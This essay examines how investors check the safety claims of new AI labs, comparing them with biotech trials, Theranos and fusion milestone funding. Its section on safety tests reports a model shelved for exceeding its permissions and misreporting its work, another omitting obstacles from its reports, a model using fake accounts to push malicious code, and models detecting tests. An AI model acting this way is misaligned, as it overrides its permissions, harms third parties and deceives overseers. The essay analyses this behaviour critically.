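The same questions apply to Mirendil. The Next Web (2026) reported in June that the company planned a model and a product for the coming months. In *Mirendil*, its investor Hamid (2026) expects a lab that automates AI research to end up with a system that can keep improving its own ability to pursue any goal people give it. He meant this as praise, but it leaves open who would choose the goals and which ones the system would refuse. Agents wrote nearly all the code for Mirendil's later training run. That run would be evidence about safety if the company also reported how often the agents did something the researcher had not authorised.

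### What the large labs publish and who grades it

OpenAI and Anthropic publish a safety report, often called a system card, when they release a major model. In its report on GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI (2026) disclosed that the model was its first to reach the "Critical" level of cybersecurity capability under its own framework. OpenAI released the model anyway, and readers can examine its reasons. The company revised the report twice in late September, first adding results from updated alignment tests and then an appendix on always-on agents that use the model. SSI's website has nothing that outsiders could correct or update in this way.

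Meta's *Muse Spark Contemplating Safety and Preparedness Report* (2026) names two people whom readers can contact and describes the company's governance and security practices along with the test results. Naming these people doesn't show that they can stop a release, but it means critics can send them questions.

The company usually chooses the tests in these reports, runs many of them and decides whether the results are acceptable, which creates a conflict of interest. Outside testers reduce that conflict, but they depend on the company for access and time. A test can also make a model look harmless because the testers didn't try hard enough to bring out its abilities. A long report doesn't guarantee that a model is safe, but it gives critics enough detail to find mistakes.

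The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, grades companies in its AI Safety Index. Its *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (July 2025) compared the tests that seven companies had published for one model each. Anthropic had reported more than ten evaluations of biological and chemical risk for Claude 4 Opus, covering 16 pages, including a trial of whether the model helped people plan to acquire a bioweapon. The institute found no such evaluations for DeepSeek's R1. Its November 2025 sheet also recorded how testers had tried to draw out a model's abilities and whether they had compared it with human experts.

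By comparison, Thinking Machines covers weapons and cyber risks in a few sentences of its post. The difference is partly fair because Inkling is less capable than the leading models and has fewer dangerous abilities to report.

None of the seven companies in the July comparison was a neolab. AMI Labs, Mirendil and Discovery Loop did not exist yet, and SSI and Thinking Machines had no model to test. But the index also grades companies on governance and safety frameworks, which a lab can have without a model, so neolabs could already be graded on those parts. Grades for published tests reward disclosure more than safety, because a lab that thoroughly documents a dangerous model can score higher than one that publishes nothing about a harmless model. Including SSI would therefore show how little it discloses, but not that its research is unsafe.

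### What is fair to expect at each stage

A lab without a model can't fairly be criticised for publishing no model tests, but it can publish more as its work advances.

| Stage | What the lab can publish |
|---|---|
| Before it trains a model | Who can stop a training run, what findings would oblige them to, how the lab will protect its models, and what outside testing it will accept |
| While it trains and uses models internally | When it tests for dangerous abilities, a summary of results, any breach of its own rules, and what its agents may do without approval |
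| When it offers a model through a service it controls | A full test report, the results of outside testing, and how it monitors misuse |
| When it releases weights | All of that, plus tests of versions with the safeguards removed, published before the release |

The detail a lab publishes about its safety testing should depend on what the model can do, because a small model that can only recognise objects in photographs doesn't need the same testing as an agent that rewrites its own training code. A lab may need to withhold test questions or findings that would help an attacker, but it can give those to an outside evaluator and publish the evaluator's conclusions.

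Thinking Machines comes closest to publishing what a lab at its stage should, though its post lacks the scores and stop conditions. Reflection AI is at the same stage and should have published its thresholds before Beam. Discovery Loop is only four months old, but its agents are already changing its models, so it could now explain how people supervise those agents.

SSI has made the strongest promise about safety of all these labs, but it has given outsiders almost no way to check it. The company is two and a half years old and says its research is ready for ten times the computing power, so it has presumably trained models to test its ideas. It could publish a framework and a summary of its internal safety tests before it uses the new computers, while keeping its training method secret.

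## Whether reputation weakens the checking of safety claims

By August 2025 SSI had raised $3 billion with no safety evidence on its website. Its investors may have asked for some in private. But there is an argument that they were less likely to ask because the founder was Ilya Sutskever. It goes roughly like this:

1. Founders earn their reputations by building capable systems, which is little guide to whether they will build safe ones.
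2. Investors would bear only a small part of the harm from an unsafe system, so they gain little by checking.
3. An investor who asks a sought-after founder hard questions can lose the deal to one who doesn't.
4. A founder who controls the company can ignore investors who raise safety concerns later.
5. Journalists, officials and other researchers defer to an eminent founder and check less carefully themselves.

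If any of these is wrong, somebody may check the lab's safety claims after all, or the claims may need less checking. Most of them seem at least partly right. But some would also be true of a lab with an unknown founder, so it is hard to say how much of the problem comes from reputation.

### Capability records and careful labs

An investor can use Bayes' rule to work out whether a founder's fame is a good sign for safety. If a careful lab is one that would stop work on a model it found to be dangerous, the likelihood ratio is the share of careful labs that have famous founders divided by the share of careless labs that do.

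Suppose 80% of careful labs and 80% of careless labs have famous founders. The ratio is 1, so if an investor thinks there is a 50% chance that a lab is careful, learning that its founder is famous leaves that chance at 50%. An agreement to let outside evaluators publish whatever they find would be more useful. If 60% of careful labs would sign one and only 15% of careless labs would, the ratio is 4, and a 50% chance becomes 80%.

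Nobody seems to have measured these shares, but a ratio near 1 is a reasonable guess for fame. Careful and careless labs recruit their leaders from the same few companies, which probably promoted those leaders for technical results.

A lab with a famous founder can pose more risk, because the founder's record makes the lab more likely to build a very capable system. Suppose that record raises the chance of building one from 5% to 8%, and half of all labs would be careless with such a system. The chance that the lab builds a very capable system and is careless with it then rises from 2.5% to 4%. A strong capability record is therefore a reason to check a lab's safety claims more thoroughly.

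Some founders also have a record in safety. Sutskever, for example, worked on OpenAI's superalignment team, which probably puts the ratio for him above 1. Breaking SSI's promises would also lose him the respect of the researchers he needs to hire, but only if people found out. If a lab publishes nothing, its founder can break a promise without anyone outside noticing, so a founder's reputation is a better safeguard at a lab that discloses its tests.

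Likomanova writes in *The Rise of Neolabs and The Talent Squeeze*, an article for Radical Ventures, that founders can build their own philosophy into a neolab, whether that means putting alignment research first or speeding up capability. Leaving a large lab therefore isn't in itself a sign of caution.

### What an investor gains by checking

Shareholders normally can't lose more than they invested, however much damage the company does. Suppose an investor puts $100 million into a lab that has a 1% chance of causing $50 billion of harm to other people, and a safety review that would halve that chance would cost the investor $1 million. The review would save the public $250 million on average but the investor only $500,000, even if the disaster would wipe out the whole stake. An investor who cares only about returns therefore won't pay for it.

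The two savings differ widely whenever the possible harm is much larger than the stake, though the figures here are invented. The gap narrows if the lab does well. Once the stake is worth $5 billion, the same review saves the investor $25 million and is easily worth buying. Investors therefore have the least reason to check safety claims at the seed round, when founders most want their money.

An expected acqui-hire further weakens investors' incentive to check safety claims. Likomanova describes a growing number of investors who see elite researchers as "an asset class in their own right". These investors may get some of their money back even if the lab's safety claims were false.

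Many investors say they have a financial reason to care about responsible AI. In *Pioneering VC Survey* (Fehlinger, 2026), 73% of 56 venture investors said that companies with stronger responsible data and AI practices were more likely to succeed financially. Among those with more than five years of experience, 83% agreed. But the organisations behind the survey promote responsible AI as an investment field, and investors who share that interest were probably more willing to answer. The survey also recorded investors' opinions, not what they had checked before investing.

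The same organisations released a due diligence toolkit for responsible AI in December 2025 and called it the first practical framework designed for venture investors. If so, early investors in SSI and Thinking Machines had no standard list of safety questions.

Older research offers some evidence that investors respond to more than promises. *Start ups and AI ethics the need to walk the talk*, an article by the law firm Gilbert + Tobin, summarises a study by researchers at New York University's Stern School of Business and Boston University. Startups with an ethical AI policy did not perform better than others, but investors seemed to reward those that backed the policy with costlier steps, such as seeking expert guidance and training employees. This makes sense, because even a careless company can quickly copy a policy. Another possible explanation is that startups with more money could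 more easily afford the training.

Even if investors rewarded those steps, they may not reward protection against disasters. A biased hiring product loses customers, so its investors suffer along with the people it treats unfairly. If someone uses a stolen model to attack a hospital, most of the harm falls on people with no connection to the lab.

### Hard questions in a crowded round

The best description of how AI founders and investors deal with technical evidence predates ChatGPT. For *Artificial Concepts of Artificial Intelligence* (2022), Winecoff and Watkins interviewed 23 entrepreneurs at 20 early-stage American startups, mostly in healthcare, business analytics and fitness. The founders said that most investors and clients couldn't evaluate an AI system or weren't interested in the details. Two had presented the science behind their products to investors, who dismissed it as a "science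 project" or a "high school project".

Some founders adjusted what they reported. One said that people wanted to see accuracy of 90% or more and didn't think about what the figure measured. If necessary, the company would count an answer as correct when it was among the model's top five guesses instead of its top three. Another founder had trained and tested on deliberately varied data so that the product would work for more people. This made the company's accuracy look worse than that of competitors with easier data and hurt it in head-to-head comparisons.

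Investors could easily misread safety test results. A lab that tries hard to make its model misbehave will report more failures than a lab that tries a few obvious prompts, so investors who compare only the failure rates will favour the lab that did less testing.

One founder told Winecoff and Watkins that investors feared passing on the next Lyft and having to explain it to their bosses five years later. The same founder said investor interest in AI was already so strong that "they find you". Founders can therefore choose among investors, and a famous founder has much more choice than the people interviewed, whose early-stage companies had mostly raised modest sums.

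A small risk of losing the deal is enough to discourage questions. Suppose the investor with $100 million hopes to triple it, for an expected profit of $200 million. If there is a 5% chance that asking for a safety review makes the founder pick someone else, the request costs the investor $10 million on average, which is 20 times what the review would save. Reputation matters most here, because an unknown founder with one offer would have to agree to the review.

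Nvidia's inspection of SSI's research shows that some investors can examine a company's work closely. Nvidia could bargain with computers that SSI wanted as well as with money. It may have asked about safety, and investors in other rounds could have made similar private checks without outsiders hearing of them.

A private check protects the public only if the investor can change what the lab does. An investor who finds a problem may decline to invest, but in an oversubscribed round a less careful investor takes their place. The lab then raises the same amount without fixing the problem, and a confidentiality agreement may stop the first investor from warning anyone. Private checks work much better when the investor is hard to replace, as Nvidia was, or when most investors make the same demands.

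A choice of investors can also help a careful founder. One entrepreneur in the interviews looked for investors who were "not afraid to lose certain revenue" over shared values, and had turned down client requests that the company was uncomfortable with. A famous founder can probably find such investors, but one who wants to avoid safety questions can also find investors who won't ask them.

### Control, patience and deference

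Investors who didn't check a lab's safety claims before investing could try to make up for it later by pressing the board. But they can't overrule a founder who controls the board, as Mira Murati reportedly does at Thinking Machines. However, founder control is bad for safety only if investors would have used their power to make the lab more careful.

Investors might do the opposite. Several entrepreneurs Winecoff and Watkins interviewed saw a conflict between venture firms' financial goals and their own long-term plans. One said venture firms might set timelines and targets that suited ordinary software but would undermine sound AI development. Investors at one entrepreneur's previous startup had wanted publicity so that they could raise the next round at a higher price. Globes also reported investor pressure on SSI for visible progress. Likomanova says neolabs attract researchers partly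 because they can work without immediate product pressure. The lack of pressure also gives a lab more time to test.

A founder's control may well do more good than harm to safety while the founder is careful and the money lasts, but it removes a check on a careless founder. Even a lab that is patient about products can rush its research, taking ten years to launch a product but training a dangerous model in its second year. Likomanova contrasts older labs, which have to deal with growing safety and regulatory demands, with neolabs "experimenting rapidly in stealth".

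Founders also can't ignore investors forever, however many board votes they hold. A lab that needs tens of billions of dollars has to raise money repeatedly, and each new lead investor can set conditions before investing. Thinking Machines' failure to raise money at a $50 billion valuation shows that investors sometimes refuse, but they refused over the price, and there is no public sign that safety was a factor.

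Little direct evidence exists on whether outsiders defer to famous founders. One healthcare entrepreneur complained to Winecoff and Watkins that the US Food and Drug Administration was "obnoxiously hard on startups because they're not known", while large drug companies benefited from existing relationships. This gives some support to the idea that even a regulator goes easier on familiar names, but it comes from someone with a grievance, and established companies may also submit better applications.

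Fame also attracts scrutiny. Newspapers reported the departures from Thinking Machines in detail, and they regularly mention that SSI has released nothing. An unknown lab with no releases would get no coverage. But journalists who write about a lab's valuation and staff aren't checking its safety claims, and they can't test a model that nobody outside the company can use. The part of the argument with the least evidence is that outsiders defer to famous founders.

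### Whether reputation is the cause

Ordinary venture investors don't seem to check safety claims much either. If investors would have skipped the checks for any founder, the founder's reputation can't be the reason they skipped them.

For *Ethical AI Development* (2022), Bessen, Impink and Seamans surveyed 225 AI startups in early 2021. The companies were about four years old and had 36 employees on average, so few were likely to resemble a neolab. Of these startups, 58% had a set of ethical AI principles, but many of those had never made a business sacrifice to follow them, such as dropping training data, dismissing an employee or turning down a sale.

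Startups that had raised money from institutional investors beyond a seed round were more likely to have written principles. In their summary of the results, though, Bessen and colleagues linked costly action to sharing data with large technology companies and having dealt with the GDPR, the European Union's privacy law, rather than to this kind of funding.

These are only correlations, and 6% of the companies contacted replied. Investors may have asked for principles, preferred startups that already had them, or funded larger companies that had more paperwork of every kind. The principles were mostly about bias and privacy. *The Cost of Ethical AI Development for AI Startups* (Bessen, Impink and Seamans, 2022), a conference version of the work, links having a policy to practices such as training against unconscious bias and looking for more diverse data. Impink (2024) reported almost the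 same share of startups with principles, 59%, in a larger set of 376 responses.

Investors would probably neglect safety even if no founder were famous, but reputation lets a founder raise more money without being checked. An unknown founder who escapes safety questions might raise $2 million, which is far too little to train a model near the frontier. Thinking Machines raised about $2 billion, reportedly without telling prospective investors what it was working on. Even if investors check famous and unknown founders equally little, the lack of checking matters far more at the famous founder's lab.

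None of these studies isolates the effect of reputation on safety checks, but an experiment could. It might work like this:

- Researchers show investors a description of an imaginary lab that promises to stop training if its model becomes dangerous.
- They randomly vary whether the founder led a well-known model, and separately whether the round is nearly full.
- Each investor may request three documents out of ten before deciding. One is the lab's written safety policy.
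- The researchers compare how often each group requests the policy.

If investors request the policy less often from famous founders even when the round has plenty of room, they are deferring to reputation. If they request it less often only when the round is nearly full, competition is the cause, and a famous founder weakens checking mainly by attracting other investors. Better information about what fame predicts might reduce deference, but only a common standard would protect an investor who fears losing the deal.

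The researchers would need about 290 investors in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in requests from 30% to 20%. A sample the size of Fehlinger's survey, which had 56 respondents, would be much too small, but Gompers and his colleagues managed to survey 885 venture capitalists. The study's main weakness is that investors who know they are being studied may ask for the safety policy more often than they would in a real deal. Researchers could check this by asking a few funds for the document requests they sent in past deals, with the names removed, and comparing what each fund asked of famous and unknown founders.

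### What tests add and where they fall short

On September 28, 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra in October as planned because the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety, according to Ray (2026), in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*. The Wall Street Journal, which broke the news earlier that day, reported that researchers had raised the concerns during internal testing, according to CNA's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026).

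Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model had improved in some ways, such as being less lazy. But it fell short of the company's standard for staying within its task and permissions and for reporting its work to users. Milwaukee Sun's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* adds that, according to the Journal, the model did not always accurately disclose what it had done.

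Nobody could have learned this from OpenAI's reputation, which was the same for GPT-6.1 Astra as for GPT-6 Astra, a model the company had released under the same leaders. The tests distinguished the two models and led to a costly decision, which is better evidence that a company takes safety seriously than a promise would be.

The episode is a limited model for other labs. OpenAI designed the tests, set the bar and judged the result, and it confirmed the decision only after a newspaper reported it. A neolab whose tests went badly might not face reporters with sources inside the company. The decision also covered a release to users, for which Jain said the bar was extremely high, but a dangerous model can do harm while only the lab's own staff are using it.

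A more basic problem is that a model may recognise that it is being tested. This doesn't necessarily change how it behaves, but testers can no longer assume that good behaviour in the test would continue outside it. Developers can also monitor models in use, but this may be getting harder. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from the UK government's AI Security Institute, reports that several of the properties that make monitoring possible seem to be weakening in the institute's tests of models before release.

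The table uses made-up rates to show how much it could matter if models recognise tests. In it, half of all models are safe, and a safe model passes the test 95% of the time. An unsafe model passes 20% of the time if it doesn't recognise the test and 90% of the time if it does.

| Do unsafe models recognise the test? | Chance the model is safe after a pass | Chance the model is safe after a failure |
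|---|---|---|
| No | 83% | 6% |
| Yes | 51% | 33% |

Once unsafe models recognise the test, a pass raises the estimated chance that a model is safe only from 50% to 51%. A failure is still informative, because it raises the chance that the model is unsafe from 50% to 67%.

AISI researchers reached a similar view of failures after an incident in July 2026. During a test of hacking skills, an earlier model, Claude Mythos 5, tried to attack real people outside the test. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that the model used fake accounts to press a developer to approve malicious code.

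*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) recreated the situation in simulations. The model often reasoned that its targets were simulated too, giving invalid justifications. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. Models from other companies gave similar results. The paper recommends that testers treat bad behaviour as important evidence of misalignment even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation.

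Good results are harder to interpret. Newer models behaved better than Mythos 5, but XenoSpectrum reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about why. Training may have improved the models, or the models may have become better at detecting tests. If two expert organisations with direct access to the models can't settle this, an investor reading a summary of test scores is very unlikely to.

*GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a commentary on OpenAI's safety report, notes that GPT-6.2 Astra scored about the same as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but showed more signs of knowing that it was being tested. Mowshowitz expects tests to become more misleading over time, so he regards similar scores as a sign that alignment has worsened. That seems right unless OpenAI's tests also became harder for models to recognise.

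OpenAI also disclosed that GPT-6.2 Astra was more likely than GPT-6 Astra to leave out known obstacles when reporting its work. This resembles one of the faults that kept GPT-6.1 Astra from release. The new model may have had a milder version of the fault, or OpenAI may have weighed it differently. Because the company published the result, readers can ask which it was, but they can't tell without knowing what standard OpenAI used to decide on release.

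Even a weak test gives an investor more information about safety than fame, a signal that careful and careless labs share equally. But the weakness of current tests makes the character of the people in charge more important, because staff who want a reassuring answer can get one fairly easily by running tests that the model recognises as tests and stopping when it passes. An investor who has to trust a founder's judgement on this should look for occasions when the founder delayed or cancelled something valuable because of a safety finding, and should ask the people who were there about it.

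## How biotech and deep-tech companies prove claims before they have sales

A biotech company can go ten years without selling anything, but its investors can learn sooner whether its drug works. Regulators make it run trials in a set order, and a bad result in any of them can end the project. Companies working on fusion power or quantum computers face no such requirement, so the US government has set up two programmes that check their progress in stages.

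### From animal studies to approval

Drug companies first test a substance in cells and animals, but the results are a weak guide to what will happen in people. *From preclinical promise to regulatory reality*, a review of 1,257 rodent studies of treatments for acute injuries, found evidence that 20% of them led to human trials. Of 83 drugs with known outcomes in people, three won approval as new treatments for the injury studied, and the review counted four more as successes with caveats.

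A company needs permission from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to test a drug on people in the United States. The FDA's *Step 3* lists what the company must submit, including animal data, details of how it makes the drug, and a plan for the trial. The agency has 30 days to respond. It can impose a "clinical hold" if, for example, the trial would expose people to unreasonable risk or the investigators are unqualified. Holds are rare, and the FDA more often suggests improvements.

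Human trials then run in three phases. Their sizes and lengths in the table come from the FDA. The success rates come from a study of 9,704 drug programmes between 2011 and 2020, summarised in *Benchmarking R&D success rates of leading pharmaceutical companies* (Schuhmacher, Hinder and colleagues, 2025). The last column is the product of the remaining rates.

| Stage | People | Usual length | Share that move on | Chance of approval at the start of the stage |
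|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phase 1: safety and dose | 20–100 | Several months | 52% | 8% |
| Phase 2: side effects and early signs of benefit | Up to several hundred | Several months to 2 years | 29% | 15% |
| Phase 3: whether the drug works | 300–3,000 | 1–4 years | 58% | 52% |
| Regulator's review | None | About a year | 91% | 91% |

Phase 2 has the highest failure rate because it is usually the first stage that tests whether a drug helps patients.

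Estimates of the overall rate vary with the method. By Schuhmacher and colleagues' count, 18 large companies won approval for 274 of the 2,092 drugs they had in trials from 2006 to 2022. The companies' rates averaged 14.3% and ranged from 8% to 23%. In *Need for NAMs*, Filipova, Boomgaarden and colleagues (2026) looked at studies going back to the 1960s and found that 80% to 91% of drugs entering trials had failed. They attribute 77% of the failures to biology, such as side effects or a lack of benefit, and the rest to business decisions and undisclosed reasons. Several of them belong to groups that oppose animal testing, and the paper argues for alternatives, but its failure rates agree with other estimates.

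Because every drug goes through the same phases, outsiders can also tell which part of a company's claim holds up. Many startups say that AI helps them find better drugs. *IQVIA Institute's Global R&D Trends 2026 Report Finds Credible Signal* (Roland, 2026) reports that 75% of AI-enabled programmes at small companies passed Phase 1 over the latest three years, well above the rate for comparable programmes, but that they did no better in Phase 2. *Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology* describes an earlier analysis with a similar pattern, in which 80% to 90% passed Phase 1 and about 40% passed Phase 2. Phase 1 mostly tests whether a molecule behaves well in the body, while Phase 2 depends on whether acting on the chosen target helps patients. Both samples are small, but they suggest that AI has improved the molecules more than the choice of targets, which would have been very hard to tell from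 the companies' own descriptions of their technology.

This evidence is slow and expensive to collect. IQVIA's *Accelerating Drug Development from First in Human to Approval* (2026) puts the median length of clinical development at ten years in 2025. Part of that time is gaps between trials, which grew by three months that year, according to the IQVIA Institute's *Global R&D Trends 2026* (2026).

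### How investors use trial results

Suppose a drug would be worth $1 billion once approved. If we ignore delay and trial costs, the rates in the table imply a value of about $79 million at the start of Phase 1, $151 million at the start of Phase 2 and $524 million at the start of Phase 3. An investor who waits for a successful Phase 2 result pays about three and a half times the price at the start of Phase 2, but the chance of approval has risen by the same factor. Leonis contrasts this with neolabs, which have no outside sequence of results to base a valuation on, so their valuations can move on a new hire or a computing deal.

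Investors can also write the sequence into a single round. Suppose a venture firm commits $60 million to a company with one drug. It pays $20 million at once for animal studies, $15 million when the FDA allows human trials, and $25 million if Phase 1 goes well. If the company has an 80% chance of getting FDA permission and then a 52% chance of passing Phase 1, the firm expects to pay:

$20 million + 0.8 × $15 million + 0.8 × 0.52 × $25 million = $42.4 million

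The firm saves an average of $17.6 million compared with paying everything at the start, and it saves the money exactly when the drug has failed. The founders carry more risk because they can't count on the later payments when they hire people or sign a lease.

About a quarter to a third of life-science venture rounds are paid in stages, according to Singapore Law Watch, which cites the law firm Cooley's figure of 28.1% for the first quarter of 2026. In October 2025 the US venture capital association added tranche terms to its model contracts. Kapen, in *Milestone Money*, sees this as recognition of how common such deals have become. Larger drug companies use staged payments even more. *Financial Contracting in Biotech Strategic Alliances* (Robinson and Stuart, 2007) examined 125 contracts that paid for early research at small biotech companies and found staged investment "ubiquitous".

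In most life-science venture rounds, investors still pay the full amount up front, so biotech investors are not uniformly strict. They need tranches less than a neolab's investors would, because a biotech company usually runs out of money around the time of its next trial result and has to raise more at a price that reflects that result. Tranches can also be badly designed. If a payment depends on starting a trial by June, the company has a reason to start by then even if the drug isn't ready.

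Lately investors have wanted even more evidence. J.P. Morgan counted 191 biotech seed and Series A rounds in 2025, down from 228 a year earlier, as funders turned to companies with some clinical data, according to BioSpace's *AI-Focused Fund Breakout Raises $114M To Support Early-Stage Biotechs*. BioCentury's *Seed and series A financing lagged biotech’s broader recovery in 1H26* (2026) reports that such rounds raised $4.4 billion in the first half of 2026. Nvidia reportedly put more than that, about $5 billion, into SSI alone.

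### Rentosertib

Rentosertib, a drug for the lung-scarring disease idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, shows how much an outsider can learn about a product years before anyone can buy it. Insilico Medicine, a biotech company, used AI to pick the protein that the drug blocks and to design the molecule. *A small-molecule TNIK inhibitor targets fibrosis in preclinical and clinical models* reports that the company took about 18 months to get from that protein to a drug candidate. It also reports the animal studies and a Phase 1 trial with 78 healthy volunteers.

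In the next trial, a small Phase 2 study called Phase 2a, doctors at 22 sites in China randomly assigned 71 patients to a placebo or one of three doses for 12 weeks. Neither patients nor doctors knew who was getting which. The trial mainly tested safety, and side effects were about as common in every group. *A Scoping Review of Emerging Treatments in the Pipeline* lists rare cases of liver damage, diarrhoea and low potassium.

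The doctors also measured forced vital capacity, the amount of air a person can breathe out after a full breath. Patients with this disease normally lose capacity. *AI Meets IPF*, the research team's own account, reports that the 18 patients who took 60 mg once a day gained an average of 98.4 mL, with a 95% confidence interval from 10.9 to 185.9. The 17 patients on placebo lost an average of 20.3 mL, with an interval from a loss of 116.1 to a gain of 75.6.

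The groups differed by about 119 mL, which would matter to a patient if the difference were real. But the groups were small, and a rough calculation from the two intervals gives a 95% range for the difference from about −10 mL to 250 mL, so the trial doesn't quite rule out that the drug had no effect. Single readings could also change the result noticeably. One placebo patient's capacity had changed by more than 600 mL between screening and the start of the trial, and an error of that size would shift the average of 17 people by about 35 mL. The team repeated the analysis without that patient and another with the same problem.

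Insilico published the group sizes, averages and intervals, so a reader who distrusts the company can do all of this arithmetic. Readers can't check Discovery Loop's claims of 5,000 improvement loops or tenfold productivity in the same way.

Insilico Medicine (2026) announced the Phase 3 trial of rentosertib in July. The trial will compare the drug with a placebo in 320 patients over 52 weeks, making it more than four times as large and as long as Phase 2a. On September 9, Insilico Medicine (2026) announced that the first patient had received a dose. The average drug at this point has about a 52% chance of approval, but rentosertib's chance may well be lower because several lung-fibrosis drugs have failed in late trials over the past decade.

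Bexotegrast, another drug for the same disease, shows why a longer trial is necessary. *The Shared Pathological Niche in Pulmonary Fibrosis* describes good Phase 2 results, including a slower loss of lung capacity with higher doses. The drug's maker, Pliant Therapeutics, nevertheless stopped a larger trial in early 2025 on the advice of the independent experts monitoring patients' safety. Investors who had treated the early result as proof lost most of their money. The trial also protected future patients, which confidence in Pliant's scientists would not have done.

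### Biotech companies that raise money on names

Biotech investors also back companies for their famous scientists. Altos Labs launched in January 2022 with $3 billion to study how to rejuvenate cells. It had no drug in human trials, but it had recruited some of the world's best-known biologists. Shinya Yamanaka, who won a Nobel Prize for turning adult cells back into stem cells, was an adviser, and Jennifer Doudna, who won one for gene editing, joined the board.

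Xaira Therapeutics launched in April 2024 with more than $1 billion in funding to design drugs with AI. It built on methods from David Baker's laboratory, and Baker won a Nobel Prize later that year. Its first chief executive, Marc Tessier-Lavigne, had resigned as president of Stanford University the year before, after an investigation found manipulated data in several papers he co-authored. It concluded that he had neither taken part in the manipulation nor known of it at the time, but had failed to correct the record firmly enough. Xaira's investors evidently decided that his years of running drug research mattered more than these findings.

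Lila Sciences, which is building automated laboratories for AI to run, is somewhere between a biotech company and a neolab. Its chief executive had co-founded ten companies at Flagship Pioneering, the firm that founded the vaccine maker Moderna. By December 2025 Lila had raised $550 million. One of its claims was that three people who were not experts in the field had used its system to find mRNA sequences more than three times as efficient as those in the leading Covid vaccines. Nangia (2025), in *Lila Sciences*, notes that the company had released no data on its claimed discoveries. An outside laboratory could test the mRNA claim fairly cheaply by putting Lila's sequences and the vaccines' sequences into the same kind of cell and measuring how much protein each produces.

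Biotech investors sometimes rely on founder reputation too, as investors did when they valued SSI. But biotech companies can raise money on reputation only for the years before the first human trial. If Altos wants to sell a drug, it will need the same regulatory permission and the same three phases of trials as an unknown company.

### Theranos

Theranos avoided most of those checks. Elizabeth Holmes founded the company in 2003, at 19, and dropped out of Stanford to run it. She told investors that its small device could run a wide range of medical tests on a few drops of blood from a finger, and by 2014 they valued the company at about $9 billion.

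Between late 2013 and 2015 Theranos raised more than $700 million, largely from rich families with little experience of medical technology. The Waltons, who own much of Walmart, invested about $150 million, Rupert Murdoch about $125 million, and the DeVos and Cox families about $100 million each. Holmes had no scientific record. The company's prestige came largely from its board, which included two former secretaries of state, George Shultz and Henry Kissinger, but few people with medical training. Neolab founders have much better credentials than Holmes had, since they have done the kind of work they are raising money for.

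Theranos's investors could have asked for several things that would have cost them almost nothing compared with what they put in:

- **A side-by-side test.** Theranos could have taken blood from 100 volunteers, run it on its device, and sent a second sample from each person to an ordinary laboratory.
- **Audited accounts.** Theranos told investors that it would have revenue of more than $100 million in 2014. The US Securities and Exchange Commission later put the real figure at little more than $100,000.
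- **A call to Pfizer.** Theranos showed investors a glowing report on its technology with Pfizer's logo on it. Theranos had written the report and added the logo itself, and Pfizer's own reviewer had advised against working with the company.

Lisa Peterson, who handled the DeVos family's investment in Theranos, testified at founder Elizabeth Holmes's trial that they had feared they would not be invited to invest if they asked too much. According to John Carreyrou, the Wall Street Journal reporter who exposed Theranos, a laboratory expert advising the pharmacy chain Walgreens asked to see Theranos's lab and to compare its results with a standard machine's. Theranos refused, but Walgreens went ahead, partly because its executives feared that a rival chain would get the deal.

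One venture firm, Google's GV, did check Theranos's product, and it didn't invest. Bill Maris, who then ran GV, said a colleague had gone to Walgreens for a Theranos test and staff there wanted to draw blood from a vein, although the product was supposed to need only a finger prick.

Regulators missed the problem for years because the FDA generally did not require approval at the time for tests that a laboratory developed and ran itself. Theranos used this exception to sell tests to the public without first showing the FDA that they worked. It obtained FDA clearance for only one test, for a herpes virus, in July 2015. Separate rules covered the laboratory itself, but according to Carreyrou, when an inspector visited in 2013, Theranos showed a room of ordinary commercial machines and not the one that held its own devices.

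An outside scientist and two young employees, Tyler Shultz (the board member's grandson) and Erika Cheung, raised the alarm. Shultz and Cheung had seen the devices fail quality checks, and both spoke to Carreyrou. In October 2015 he reported that at the end of 2014 Theranos was using its own device for only 15 of more than 240 tests. Cheung had also written to the federal agency that oversees laboratories. Its inspectors found problems that put patients in immediate danger, and in 2016 the agency revoked the laboratory's licence. Theranos cancelled two years of results from its devices. The company closed in 2018, and in 2022 a jury convicted Holmes of defrauding investors.

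The outside scientist was John Ioannidis, a Stanford professor known for his work on unreliable research. In February 2015, eight months before Carreyrou's article, he wrote in the medical journal JAMA that he could find no peer-reviewed papers from Theranos, and he called this "stealth research". He could say only that nobody outside the company was in a position to know whether the tests worked.

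In 2019 Ioannidis, Ioana Cristea and Eli Cahan looked at health startups worth $1 billion or more and found that most had published little. Two companies, 23andMe and Adaptive Biotechnologies, had published almost half of the papers, and companies with higher valuations did not tend to publish more. Some of the startups sold insurance or software, and scientific papers may not be the right evidence for those products. The finding still suggests that investors in health companies don't insist on published evidence when regulators don't require it, so biotech's good record of testing claims owes more to the FDA than to investors.

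### Fusion and quantum computing

Fusion companies want to generate electricity by joining light atoms, as the sun does. They have no sales and won't for years. In 2023 the US Energy Department started paying some of them for results through its Milestone-Based Fusion Development Program. A company and the department agree on milestones and a fixed sum for each. The company spends its investors' money to reach a milestone, and the department pays only after reviewers have confirmed the result.

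The department borrowed the idea from NASA, which used it from 2006 to get private companies to build cargo spacecraft. NASA's first two partners were SpaceX and Rocketplane Kistler. Rocketplane Kistler failed to raise the private money it had promised. NASA ended its agreement with the company in 2007 after paying about $32 million of a possible $207 million, and gave most of the rest to a competitor.

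The Energy Department chose eight fusion companies in May 2023 and committed $46 million for the first 18 months. A year later it reported that they had since raised more than $350 million from private investors. The department's support may have helped them raise that money, but investors may have favoured the same companies anyway.

The confirmed results are specific. Zap Energy passed a milestone by firing more than 1,000 plasma shots in a row on a test machine over about three hours. In September 2025 Commonwealth Fusion Systems announced that the department had validated tests of its magnet technology and paid it $8 million, the programme's largest payment at the time. Neither company has shown that it can build a power plant or sell electricity at a competitive price. But an investor in Commonwealth no longer has to rely on the company's own claims about the magnet, which is one of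 the hardest parts of its design.

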